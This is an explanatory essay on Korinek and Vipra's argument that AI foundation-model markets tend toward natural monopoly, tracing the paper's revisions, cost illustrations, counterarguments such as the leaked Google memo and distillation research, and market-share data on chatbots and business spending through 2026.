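# Korinek and Vipra's forecast that scaling concentrates the market for AI foundation models

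## The 2023 argument: high training costs point towards natural monopoly

In September 2023 the economist Anton Korinek and the policy researcher Jai Vipra forecast that a few firms would continue to control the market for the most capable AI models. They reasoned that training such a model costs an enormous amount, while running it afterwards costs little, and that in industries with that pattern the biggest seller has the lowest cost per sale. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) therefore saw a tendency towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more firms could.

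Korinek and Vipra study foundation models, which are large AI models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses. The best known are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which process and generate text. The monopoly argument concerns only frontier models, the most capable foundation models available at a given time.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, issued the first version as a working paper. Korinek was at the University of Virginia, and Vipra held a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They revised the paper as *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024) for a panel meeting of the journal *Economic Policy* on 4 and 5 April 2024. In its publicity, *AI monopolies*, the journal warned of one or two providers controlling much of the economy, which is blunter than the paper's abstract. The Institute for New Economic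 Thinking (INET) published the work as a working paper in October 2024 under a new title, *Concentrating Intelligence*. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) published an updated version under the same title a month later. The journal article, *Concentrating intelligence* (2025), is in *Economic Policy*, volume 40, issue 121, pages 225–256.

Korinek and Vipra's use of the phrase "natural monopoly" roughly reflects how confident they were at each stage. They used it in the 2023 abstract but left it out of the 2024 abstracts, in a year when rivals caught up with GPT-4. In 2025 they used it again, to describe something that might develop later.

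### The cost of a model

A lab's spending has three parts. Pre-training, the costly first stage, produces the foundation model. It requires data, energy, expensive engineers' time and above all compute, the computing power needed to train or run a model. Vipra and Korinek cited an estimate by *The Economist* that GPT-4 had cost over $100 million to train. The lab pays this cost before it has any customers, and the cost doesn't rise as more customers use the model.

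Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, usually labelled dataset to adapt the model to a purpose. It costs far less than the initial training, partly because the customer often brings the data. A healthcare provider, for example, already holds records of how it treated its patients. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests, and its cost grows with use. Labs price it by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a syllable. Korinek and Vipra took inference costs to be low but were less sure about this. A single answer costs little, but a business may need millions a day, and they left open how many answers it takes to replace one worker.

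High fixed costs and low running costs give economies of scale: average cost falls as one firm produces more. In symbols,

average cost = F/Q + c

where F is the cost of training, Q the number of tokens the firm sells and c the cost of inference per token.

A hypothetical example, which is not from Korinek and Vipra's paper, shows the size of the effect. Suppose the training cost F is $130 million, the cost c of producing a million tokens is $10, and customers buy 100 trillion tokens over the model's life. If one firm serves the whole market, training adds $1.30 per million tokens, so the firm's average cost is $11.30. If four firms each train an equally good model and split the market evenly, each spreads $130 million over 25 trillion tokens. Training then adds $5.20 per million tokens, and each firm's average cost is $15.20.

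Both cost figures come from Korinek and Vipra's NBER version. The research group Epoch estimated that the compute for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million. OpenAI charged $10 for a million tokens from its GPT-4o model, a price Korinek and Vipra thought was close to cost. The market size is invented. The training figure leaves out salaries and trial runs, and such estimates are uncertain. In April 2024, Korinek and Vipra had put the cost of Gemini at around $630 million, about three quarters of it for compute. The result depends heavily on the inputs chosen.

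| Training cost | Tokens sold in the whole market | Average cost per million tokens, one firm | Average cost per million tokens, four equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130 million | 100 trillion | $11.30 | $15.20 |
| $630 million | 100 trillion | $16.30 | $35.20 |
| $130 million | 1,000 trillion | $10.13 | $10.52 |

If training costs and the market both grow tenfold, the figures return to $11.30 and $15.20. So high training costs alone do not determine how many firms can survive. The market moves towards one supplier if training costs grow faster than demand, but it can support several if they grow more slowly.

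Economies of scope, where one firm can supply several products more cheaply than separate firms can, also push the market towards natural monopoly. With minor changes, a language model that plans holidays can also check computer code, so a single training run can serve many industries. Vipra and Korinek expected these savings to be very large. They also saw a limit, because the companies that use the models own most of the data for fine-tuning. A lab that wanted to sell healthcare itself would have to buy data that its customers already have.

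### Why a cheaper monopoly is still a worry

In the illustration, four firms spend $520 million on training when $130 million would be enough. The other $390 million pays for three more models that perform the same tasks. Korinek and Vipra conceded in a footnote that a single producer would be efficient in an ideal world, because training several large models for the same work duplicates costs.

A single producer need not pass the saving on to its customers, however. A rival hoping to win a quarter of the market would lose money at any price below $15.20, so a monopolist with a cost of $11.30 could charge $15 with little fear of that rival. Vipra and Korinek expected a monopolist to raise prices, reduce output and put less effort into quality, as monopolies usually do. They also described harms particular to AI. An error in one widely used model would spread to every business built on it.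 The provider could cut off a customer to take over its business, and it would have the money and the motive to influence its own regulation.

Korinek and Vipra were less certain that concentration would be bad for safety. Labs in a close race may skimp on safety research, and a regulator can watch three developers more easily than thirty. But monopoly profits could pay for faster progress towards dangerous systems. They recommended keeping the market contestable rather than targeting a particular number of firms. In a contestable market, new firms can realistically enter, which puts pressure on incumbents even when there are few of them. They also proposed utility-style regulation and, as a last resort, break-ups.

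### Barriers to entry

A market with economies of scale can still be open to anyone with enough money. The rest of the 2023 argument is about why money might not be enough to enter, or why the amount needed would keep rising.

The argument rests mainly on the cost of compute. Researchers had found "scaling laws", which predict how much a model improves as its developer trains it with more compute, so a lab could fairly dependably get a better model by spending more. Vipra and Korinek cited estimates that the compute used to train large models was doubling about every ten months, and a projection that, on current trends, a single training run would cost more by 2036 than the US economy produces in a year. The projection is best read as proof that the trend must slow. Vipra and Korinek wrote that compute costs in 2023 were "not high enough to deter entry for long" at the existing level of performance,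 and that the serious barrier would be the cost of training larger models in the future. The forecast therefore depends on labs continuing to scale up and on customers continuing to want the largest models.

Data was running short too. The public internet held around 100 trillion words, and by one estimate developers would exhaust its professionally edited text by 2024. This shortage favours companies such as Google, which hold emails, documents and videos that nobody else can use. It also gives labs a reason for vertical integration, in which a single company, or a group linked by contracts or investment, controls several stages of production. Developers can generate artificial training data, but this takes compute, which is also scarce.

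Few engineers knew how to build a frontier model, and most of them already worked for the leading labs, so an entrant had to outbid their employers. Labs had also grown more secretive. Google published the Transformer, the design underlying all these models, in 2017, but OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and architecture.

Korinek and Vipra expected an early lead to last only if the leader kept spending on products, marketing and distribution. Following earlier research on first-mover advantage, they based this on how fast the technology was changing and how fast the market was growing. They judged that the technology was advancing in occasional jumps and that the market was growing quickly. They added that models able to improve themselves would change this analysis entirely, an idea they developed further in 2024.

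Korinek and Vipra gave even less weight to network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. They called such effects "relatively minor" beside the economies of scale, though conversations with users can become training data and guides to writing prompts tend to cover the most popular model. People stay on social networks and online marketplaces because everyone else is there, but an AI lab's customers have little such reason to stay when a rival offers a better model.

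### What the authors predicted

In 2023, Vipra and Korinek expected the frontier to have "a single, or a small number of, producers", able to set the price of the leading models. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, because older chips are cheaper and more plentiful, smaller models need fewer of them, and many more engineers have the necessary skills. They also wrote that the potential market was so large that more than one firm might survive at the frontier despite the tendency towards natural monopoly (the last row of the table shows why).

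Korinek and Vipra gave no date and no measure of concentration, so their forecast is rather loose. It would fit a frontier with either one firm or four. Many suppliers at the frontier, or newcomers who keep reaching it cheaply, would clearly contradict it.

The market in mid-2023 fit the argument. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March, and Korinek and Vipra judged that only Google's PaLM 2 came close. They measured market shares by estimated visits to chatbot websites in July 2023, and OpenAI's ChatGPT was clearly ahead. They guessed the figure for Microsoft's Bing from the growth in its traffic since January, and website visits are a poor stand-in for revenue. The next version of the paper added spending figures for all of 2023, which show a similar pattern. OpenAI received 39% of spending on generative AI and Microsoft, whose products ran on OpenAI's models, received 30%, compared with 7%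 for Google. There were already many other developers behind the leaders, many of them working with LLaMA, a family of models that Meta had released to researchers.

### The leaked Google memo

The best-known argument against the forecast was based on that crowd and was circulating before the forecast appeared. On 4 May 2023, *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) reproduced an internal Google memo that had turned up on a public Discord server. *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) named the memo's author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer. The investor Warren Buffett uses "moat" to mean a lasting advantage that keeps competitors away. Sernau thought that neither Google nor OpenAI had one and that free models would overtake both. Patel and Ahmad noted that they disagreed.

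Sernau's evidence was the burst of work in the weeks after someone leaked LLaMA's parameters in early March 2023. Parameters are the numbers that training produces, and running a model requires them. Hobbyists and academics fine-tuned LLaMA for about $100 each time with a method that adjusts only a small part of the model. One university team spent $300 on a chatbot that it rated as equal to Google's. In a test of another chatbot, Koala, people preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau asked who would pay for a restricted product when a free one was about as good.

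The memo mainly challenges the idea that whoever pays for pre-training can keep the benefit. It does little to dispute that pre-training is expensive, because most of these projects started from a model that Meta had paid to pre-train.

Vipra and Korinek granted that trade secrets might not be the main barrier, and that a company could dominate by owning the ecosystem in which others build. They relied on *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley, to reject the claim that small models could approach large ones by training on the large models' outputs.

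The Berkeley group fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of data, largely conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of these imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But standard tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on anything the training data did not cover heavily. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, orderly style, and the raters had missed their factual errors. Starting from a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data. In the conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) softened the conclusion, acknowledging that imitation is useful for teaching a model to follow instructions, but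 kept the finding about base models.

This only partly answers the memo. It refutes the claim that a $100 model can rival GPT-4. But if the base model matters most, Sernau's argument applies again once a company gives away a strong one, and the Berkeley results don't show whether companies will do that. Vipra and Korinek thought that free models might eventually catch up, but noted that somebody would still have to recover the cost of the compute. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are now much closer to the frontier than they were in 2023.

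Later work on distillation (training one model on another's outputs) mostly supports the Berkeley group's findings, though it makes the technique look more valuable. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small open model trained on the written-out reasoning of frontier models improved from under 1% to 52–55% on a test of school mathematics. On a harder test it reached only 12–16%, compared with 11% after training on questions and answers alone. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) attributes most of the gain from a related method to problems that the small model could already solve some of the time. According to *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)* (2026), distilled models lengthen their reasoning by about the same factor on easy and hard problems, and do not acquire the teacher's ability to put effort where it is worthwhile.

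Labs with strong base models seem to gain more from distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and so gain capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them. Anthropic competes with these companies and has campaigned for limits on chip exports to China, so there is reason for some caution about its view of how much they owe to Claude. The practice is widespread. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output.

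Distillation lowers F in the cost formula for a follower but not for the leader. This strengthens competition behind the frontier, which Korinek and Vipra expected anyway. It also gives the leader less time to earn back what it spent, a problem they hardly considered in 2023.

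## The 2024 revision: a competitive market and two routes to concentration

Korinek and Vipra rewrote much of their paper because rivals caught up with GPT-4 during 2024. The draft they took to the April panel still described two firms at the frontier. They ranked labs by MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem-solving in 57 subjects, using figures from February. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 90.1 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra 90.0. Mistral, a French lab, came next with 81.2, Inflection was fourth with 79.6, and Anthropic was sixth with 78.5. Korinek and Vipra expected new models from Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's company xAI, but thought it unclear whether any could compete with the two leaders.

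This ranking was out of date before the panel met. In March Anthropic briefly led LMSYS, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff. By November Korinek and Vipra counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which they took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. Its rise weakens the 2023 argument that talent and secrecy are barriers to entry, since money evidently overcame them. It is weaker evidence against the barrier of cost, because few entrants can raise money as Musk can.

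### How close the leading models were

On LMSYS, two models answer the same request and a user picks the better answer. The scores work like chess ratings, so the gap between two models gives the chance that one beats the other:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

On 4 November 2024 OpenAI's best model scored 1340 and Google's 1303, a 37-point gap that gives OpenAI's model a 55.3% chance of beating Google's. Its chance was 57.7% against Anthropic's model, which was in fourth place, and about 60% against Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that scored 1267. By 26 November Google had caught up with OpenAI, according to *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure*, Markus' Academy's notes of a talk that Korinek gave that day.

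The count of 16 labs makes the frontier look more crowded than it was, because these labs had surpassed a model that finished training more than two years earlier, in summer 2022. The original GPT-4 scored 1186 in November 2024, and OpenAI's newest model would have beaten it about 71% of the time. LMSYS also measures which answers people like, and the Berkeley experiments on imitation models had shown that raters easily mistake a confident style for accuracy. The three Chinese models in the top ten may have gained from tuning for chat, according to the notes from Markus' Academy.

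### Prices close to running cost

Models this similar are close substitutes, which is bad for the firms that sell them. In Bertrand competition, even two firms with the same product will undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of supplying one more unit. For an AI lab, that cost is inference, so the price covers running the model and leaves nothing to pay for training it. If the four labs in the earlier cost example all charged $10 per million tokens, each would lose the $130 million it had spent on training.

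Korinek and Vipra judged that the market was close to this. They cited observers who thought the leading labs barely covered their variable costs, and noted signs that some were selling below cost. The price of a given amount of output from OpenAI's models had dropped by 92% in under 20 months. A falling price doesn't prove that margins are thin, because running costs may be falling too. Korinek and Vipra conceded in a footnote that below-cost pricing is hard to identify in a young industry with high fixed costs.

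Meta went further and released Llama for free. It earns its money from advertising, so a free model did not undercut its main business. Its first Llama model was also too far behind the frontier to attract many paying users.

Labs must eventually recover their training costs, and the investors who cover their losses until then are betting on much larger profits later. Korinek and Vipra saw two ways in which those profits might end up with only a few firms. Rivals might drop out until the market tipped in favor of a few firms, or labs might combine with companies that already dominated chips, cloud computing or data.

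### Market tipping

The precedent for tipping is the digital platforms of the early 2000s. As Korinek and Vipra describe it, a first mover attracted many rivals, which lost money for years in the hope of dominating the market. Eventually only one or a few companies survived, and they earned monopoly profits. If AI follows the same path, the price war of 2024 was an early stage of concentration. But a market that was going to stay competitive would have looked much the same, so low prices alone don't show whether the market will concentrate. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) reports that prices were still falling in June 2026.

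Korinek and Vipra took their list of four forces behind platform tipping from the economist Doh-Shin Jeon, who was the discussant of their paper at the April panel, according to the Economic Policy (2024) programme. The April draft does not contain the list, so Jeon's comments may have prompted them to add it.

Economies of scale and scope are as large for foundation models as for platforms, and training costs are rising much faster than platforms' costs did. Network effects are much weaker, as Korinek and Vipra had already argued in 2023. Users generate data that improves the model and so attracts more users, but this effect is modest, and the data is not the main source of better quality. User inertia makes it much harder for a competitor to win customers. Korinek's summary for general readers, INET's *Neural Network Effects*, attributes this inertia to the expense of switching and the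 effort of learning a new system. Flat monthly fees increase it by discouraging people from subscribing to a second chatbot.

The 2024 figures are some evidence of customer inertia. Rivals had nearly matched OpenAI's models, yet OpenAI kept a large lead in users and revenue. Investors valued it at $157 billion in October, compared with $40–50 billion each for xAI and Anthropic. But the spending shares that Korinek and Vipra quote date from the end of 2023, when few rivals had anything as good as GPT-4, so those shares can't show whether customers stayed with OpenAI once rivals had caught up.

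Data feedback can help a laggard rather than the leader if the returns to extra data fall quickly enough, according to Gans's *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Korinek and Vipra cite. To illustrate what "quickly enough" might mean, suppose the leader has ten times as many users and ten times as much data as a rival, and both firms double their data in a year. If every doubling improves a model by the same amount, the gap stays the same. If each doubling brings a smaller improvement than the one before, the rival improves more than the leader and starts catching up. The leader pulls away only if later doublings bring larger improvements than earlier ones.

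Gans concludes that market power will depend mainly on whether firms can trade data with one another. Similarly, in the model from *Is It AI or Data That Drives Market Power?* (Mihet, Gomes and Rishabh, 2025), better AI mostly benefits firms that already have a lot of data, but firms with weaker AI can still compete if they get access to processed data.

### The intelligence feedback loop

Korinek and Vipra add another force that platforms did not have. In April 2024 it appeared only in a footnote about a model that could improve itself without human help. By the autumn they described a more ordinary version, which they called the intelligence feedback loop. AI models already did part of the programming at AI labs, and Google had announced that AI produced more than 25% of its new code. A lab with better models than its rivals can therefore use them to build the next ones faster, extending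 its lead. If a model could eventually do the work alone, the leading lab might end up with a large monopoly.

Korinek and Vipra add the condition that further progress must not become difficult too quickly. Otherwise a lab could use up its extra speed on harder problems and gain no advantage. The lab must also keep its best models to itself, at least for a while, because selling its best coding model would also speed up its competitors' engineers. Finally, the loop can only widen an existing lead. The top four labs' public models were nearly level in November 2024, so any large lead would have had to be in unreleased models.

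### Whether costs or the market grow faster

The earlier cost example showed that the number of firms depends on whether training costs or demand grows faster. Korinek and Vipra saw rising costs as "a growing force towards natural monopoly", but they were unsure whether the required investment or expected profits would rise faster.

They have no formal model of this race. A simple illustration, which is not theirs, is:

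number of firms = profit pool / training cost per firm

The profit pool is the total customers pay the labs, minus the cost of inference. Suppose it is large enough today to pay for eight frontier models, one per firm. Korinek and Vipra use an estimate that spending on training compute grows by a factor of 3.09 a year. If the profit pool doubles every year, then after two years it can support 8 × (2/3.09)² firms, or about three. If it quadruples every year, it can support about thirteen. In April Korinek and Vipra gave a 90% confidence range of 2.34 to 3.63 for this growth factor, and the number of firms varies a good deal within that range.

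| Yearly growth in training cost | Firms after two years if the profit pool doubles yearly | Firms after two years if the profit pool quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 2.34 times | about 6 | about 23 |
| 3.09 times | about 3 | about 13 |
| 3.63 times | about 2 | about 10 |

The profit pool depends on how the firms compete. Under Bertrand pricing it is zero however much customers spend, so none of the competing firms can recover its training costs. For eight firms to survive, their models must differ enough for each to charge more than its running cost. When some firms leave, the rest can raise their prices, which is how a shake-out ends.

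The illustration also takes the cost of training as given, but labs choose how much to spend. The economist John Sutton studied the effects of such choices in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). In some industries, every firm pays roughly the same fixed cost to enter, and a larger market has room for more firms. In others, a firm can win customers by spending more on research or advertising. Sutton called this spending an endogenous sunk cost, because firms decide how large it is and cannot get it back. When such a market grows, winning customers becomes more valuable, so every firm spends more, and the number of firms may not rise.

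If a lab must spend a quarter of the profit pool on training to keep up with its rivals, only four labs can break even. If the pool grows tenfold and the labs raise their training budgets to match, only four can still break even.

Sutton's theory, which Korinek and Vipra do not use, fits their account well because scaling laws describe how quality rises with spending. How much this limits the number of firms depends on what customers will pay for the best model. According to Markus' Academy, Korinek said that each increase in compute brings a smaller absolute improvement than the last. If many customers settle for a cheaper model that is nearly as good, a lab gains less by outspending its rivals, and more labs can survive.

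### The trillion-dollar model

In April 2024, Korinek and Vipra wrote that, on a "naive extrapolation", a company might spend over $1 trillion on one model before the end of the decade. This is their most striking figure for the growth of costs, but also one of their weakest. They started from Google's Gemini, which came out in December 2023 and cost an estimated $630 million. If that cost is multiplied by 3.09 each year, it reaches $1 trillion in mid-2030. At 2.34, the lower end of their range, it reaches $1 trillion in 2032.

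By October Korinek and Vipra had replaced the $630 million with Epoch's estimate of $130 million, but they still wrote of trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. At the same growth rate, $130 million becomes $1 trillion in late 2031. The new figure covers only compute, which made up about three quarters of the old one. The estimate for compute alone therefore fell by more than two thirds, from roughly $470 million to $130 million.

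The growth rate may also be too high. Korinek and Vipra's bibliography includes newer work in which Epoch estimates that costs grow by a factor of two to three each year and expects the largest models to cost over $1 billion by 2027. If costs only double each year, they would rise from $130 million per model to $1 trillion in late 2036. In his November talk, according to Markus' Academy, Korinek gave much higher figures of $10 billion per model in 2026 and $1 trillion by 2030.

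Customer spending on generative AI, about $3 billion in 2023, would also have to more than double every year until 2030 just to equal the cost of training one trillion-dollar model, with nothing left for inference. Korinek and Vipra recognised that no sector can grow faster than the whole economy for ever, though they added that advanced AI might speed up economic growth. Their case for concentration requires only that training costs rise faster than profits, not that they reach a trillion dollars.

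### Vertical integration

Concentration could also spread to AI models from neighbouring markets. The main danger is foreclosure, in which a company withholds something its rivals need or makes it expensive. A cloud company with its own AI lab could refuse to rent chips to other labs, and a software company could keep competing models out of its office programs.

Nvidia already dominated the supply of chips. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that in February 2024 it had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main chips for AI. The notes from Markus' Academy give its share as 92% and its gross profit margin as 75%, so customers paid about four times what the chips cost to produce. The two shares come from different sources, so they do not show a decline.

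Integration has benefits too. When two companies in a supply chain both have market power, each adds a markup and the customer pays both, whereas a merged company adds only one. Suppose a product costs $20 to make, and customers buy 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price. If a monopoly supplier sells through a monopoly retailer, the price is $80 and customers buy 20 units. If the two merge, the most profitable price is $60 and customers buy 40 units. Customers pay less per unit, and the merged company earns more than the two did separately.

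This benefit is small if labs already price close to running cost, because a merger would then remove little markup. Making chips in-house saves more, since it avoids Nvidia's margin. Google trains its models on its own chips, Tensor Processing Units, and Amazon and Microsoft were designing their own. Integration can also prevent hold-up, where a supplier raises prices once a customer has built its systems around the supplier's product.

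Microsoft had provided OpenAI with close to $14 billion and was its exclusive cloud provider. It was also developing competing models, and Korinek and Vipra warned that it could use its position "to strangle OpenAI". Yet Microsoft's money had helped pay for the models that made OpenAI the leader. In October 2024, OpenAI used its own bargaining power to insist that its new investors, including Nvidia, not invest in rival labs.

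Inflection's end was closer to a merger, although Microsoft did not buy the company. It hired the founders and most of the staff, and agreed to a $650 million licensing deal. Korinek and Vipra called this an "acquisition-by-proxy" and pointed to similar deals between Amazon and Adept and between Google and Character.ai. They thought an important reason for these deals was that the startups had realised how few firms the market could support. A lab that can't afford its next training run is easy for a larger company to take over, so rising costs can lead to integration as well as to tipping.

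Labs and their partners were also becoming more involved in the applications that use their models. Google and Microsoft had built AI into Gmail and Office, and OpenAI had given a few companies, such as Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, access to GPT-4 before their competitors. *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025) places the greatest risk of tipping, lock-in and foreclosure in applications, particularly on phones, where companies can integrate a model with the operating system.

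Most of these cases show that a company could shut out rivals, not that it did. Data comes closest to an exception, because Google and Meta trained models on material from their own platforms, such as YouTube and Facebook, while companies with a lot of data were restricting the crawlers that other labs use to collect it.

### How firm the forecast is

Korinek and Vipra's language became more cautious during 2024, though not consistently. In October they called tipping and vertical integration "highly plausible and concerning" and wrote that antitrust authorities "should aim to prevent" them. A month later they called both only "plausible" and suggested that authorities "may want to analyze" them.

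Korinek and Vipra wrote in the November abstract that economies of scale and scope "may create a tendency" towards greater concentration in the future, and they kept that wording in the 2025 journal article. But in the November conclusion they wrote that the market "exhibits a strong tendency toward concentration", almost the same words they had used in their 2023 summary, when GPT-4 had few rivals.

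The two statements are compatible if the strong tendency comes from costs and the "may" allows for a market that grows fast enough to offset them. Still, the conclusion reads as a much more confident forecast than the abstract. Neither gives a date, a probability or a level of market share that would count as concentrated.

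## How the market has developed since 2024

In May 2026, Anthropic had about 9% of the traffic to chatbot websites. One investor estimated that it received 55% of business spending on direct access to language models that year. Both numbers may be right, but they would lead to quite different conclusions about Korinek and Vipra's forecast, which does not specify how to measure a firm's share.

Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, looks at turnover, tokens, downloads and web traffic, and finds that comparable data covering the whole market are hard to get. Turnover excludes models that people use for free, downloads exclude models that their owners keep private, and web traffic excludes software that calls a model directly. Token counts give the same weight to output from cheap and expensive models. Thomas argues that where no overall share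 can be calculated, the analysis has to turn to effects on competition. Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, proposes a dashboard of several indices, including entry, switching and access to inputs.

### Chatbots

OpenAI's lead among chatbots has shrunk a lot. The table below shows shares of worldwide web traffic, taken second-hand from *赢家通吃，还是百花齐放？* ("Winner takes all, or a hundred flowers?"), an essay by the Chinese commentator 防冷涂的腊 (2026).

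The squared shares are for calculating the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration. It is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of ten equal firms scores 1,000.

| Chatbot | Share, May 2025 | Squared | Share, May 2026 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 76.4% | 5,837 | 52.7% | 2,777 |
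| Gemini (Google) | 8.9% | 79 | 27.3% | 745 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 1.6% | 3 | 8.9% | 79 |
| All three | 86.9% | 5,919 | 88.9% | 3,602 |

(The totals use unrounded squares.) The other firms hardly affect the index, since even one company with all of the remaining 11.1% in 2026 would add only 123 points. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which rises from about 1.7 to 2.8. The market is still very concentrated, as the 2023 US merger guidelines class any market with an index above 1,800 as "highly concentrated".

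The market moved away from a single dominant firm, while the top three firms' combined share rose by two percentage points. This fits the forecast of "a small number of producers" but is evidence against the market tipping towards the first mover.

App data show a similar pattern. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower for the end of May. ChatGPT had 46.4% of monthly users, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, which together add 3,026 points to the index. The underlying user numbers imply a total of about 2.4 billion, which probably double-counts people who use two assistants. Tech Newsday also reports that the three accounted for 89% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps. According to PPC Land, France's competition authority found that the three companies behind these assistants had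 over 84% of the world market for AI agents.

ChatGPT's traffic probably grew even as its share fell. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* that visits to generative AI websites rose 70% to 9.5 billion a month. If the shares in the table apply to that growth, ChatGPT's own traffic rose by about 17%, and its rivals took most of the new visits. Its rivals may also be getting better at keeping their users. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* that the proportion of new users still on Claude's website after six months rose from 25% to 45%.

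### Business customers

Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue. It reported $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in the filing for its stock-market listing, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI, which is still private, had revenue of $10 billion in the same quarter, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

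Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of the sales in some of these channels, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for a model and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic would count $100 under its method and OpenAI would count $80 under its own. This difference would have to account for $7 billion a quarter to cancel out Anthropic's lead.

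In late 2024 OpenAI was far ahead in revenue, and Korinek and Vipra thought user inertia might help keep a leader in front. Less than two years later OpenAI was second. The order could change again, since OpenAI grew slightly faster than Anthropic in the third quarter.

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business spending on language models between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates by the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures that are reproduced in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026). Anthropic's share rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. Although the leader changed, these three firms' contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, barely moved, from 2,693 to 2,770, and their joint share rose from 69% to 88%.

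Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, reports that Menlo's 2026 estimate gives Anthropic 55%, close to double OpenAI's share. Anthropic's share alone would contribute 3,025 points, more than all three firms did a year earlier. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and benefits if others think Anthropic is winning. The estimate covers only API spending, which is what customers pay to call a model from their own software. Pejic points out that this leaves out much of Google's business, because Google bundles AI into its office programs and cloud services. Still, by this measure the market is becoming more concentrated, and the leader is not the firm most people expected in 2023.

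### New developers

The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of developers on what it calls the AI Economic Frontier rose from two to eight over about three years. A model is on this frontier if no other offers higher quality at the same price. A cheap and fairly weak model can therefore qualify, so the OECD's figure of eight is not a count of firms that make frontier models in Korinek and Vipra's sense. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic", though it found that models stayed on the frontier for only a few months.

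Most of the newcomers release open-weight models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. (Some of the researchers work for Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models.) The number of model developers on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. By December, 75 of them made open-weight models and 10 made closed ones, and the number making closed models had not changed since April. Korinek and Vipra expected a similar market in 2023, with many developers behind the frontier and few firms able to charge for exclusive access to a model.

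DeepSeek is the best-known open-weight developer. Its models peaked at 20% of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2025. All open-weight models together rose from about 25% of tokens in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as customers took up a new closed coding model from xAI. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. In March 2026 the best closed model led the best open-weight one by only 3.4%, according to 防冷涂的腊.

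It is a little surprising, then, that open-weight models did not take more of the market. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss real differences in quality, or that customers worry about privacy and support. A model in Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* predicts that customers who value AI least will take the cheap open-weight model, those who value it most will stay with the closed lab's premium model, and the lab will cut its prices for those in between.

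xAI and Meta show how hard it is to turn a good model into a business. xAI briefly had the largest share on OpenRouter in 2025, and in March 2026 it was still among the top four labs on the Arena leaderboard (formerly LMSYS). Yet by December Pejic, writing about the whole market, thought that xAI's Grok, now part of SpaceX, and Meta's Llama both lacked clout. On OpenRouter, Llama was one of several model families with between 1% and 10% of tokens in 2025. Korinek and Vipra took xAI's rise as evidence that anyone with enough money could enter. That still seems right for building a frontier model, but much less so for winning customers.

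### The RBB study

The most optimistic assessment is *Generative AI* (2026), a study the consultancy RBB Economics prepared for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade body that campaigns on competition policy. RBB found the evidence consistent with effective competition and recommended vigilance rather than broad, pre-emptive regulation.

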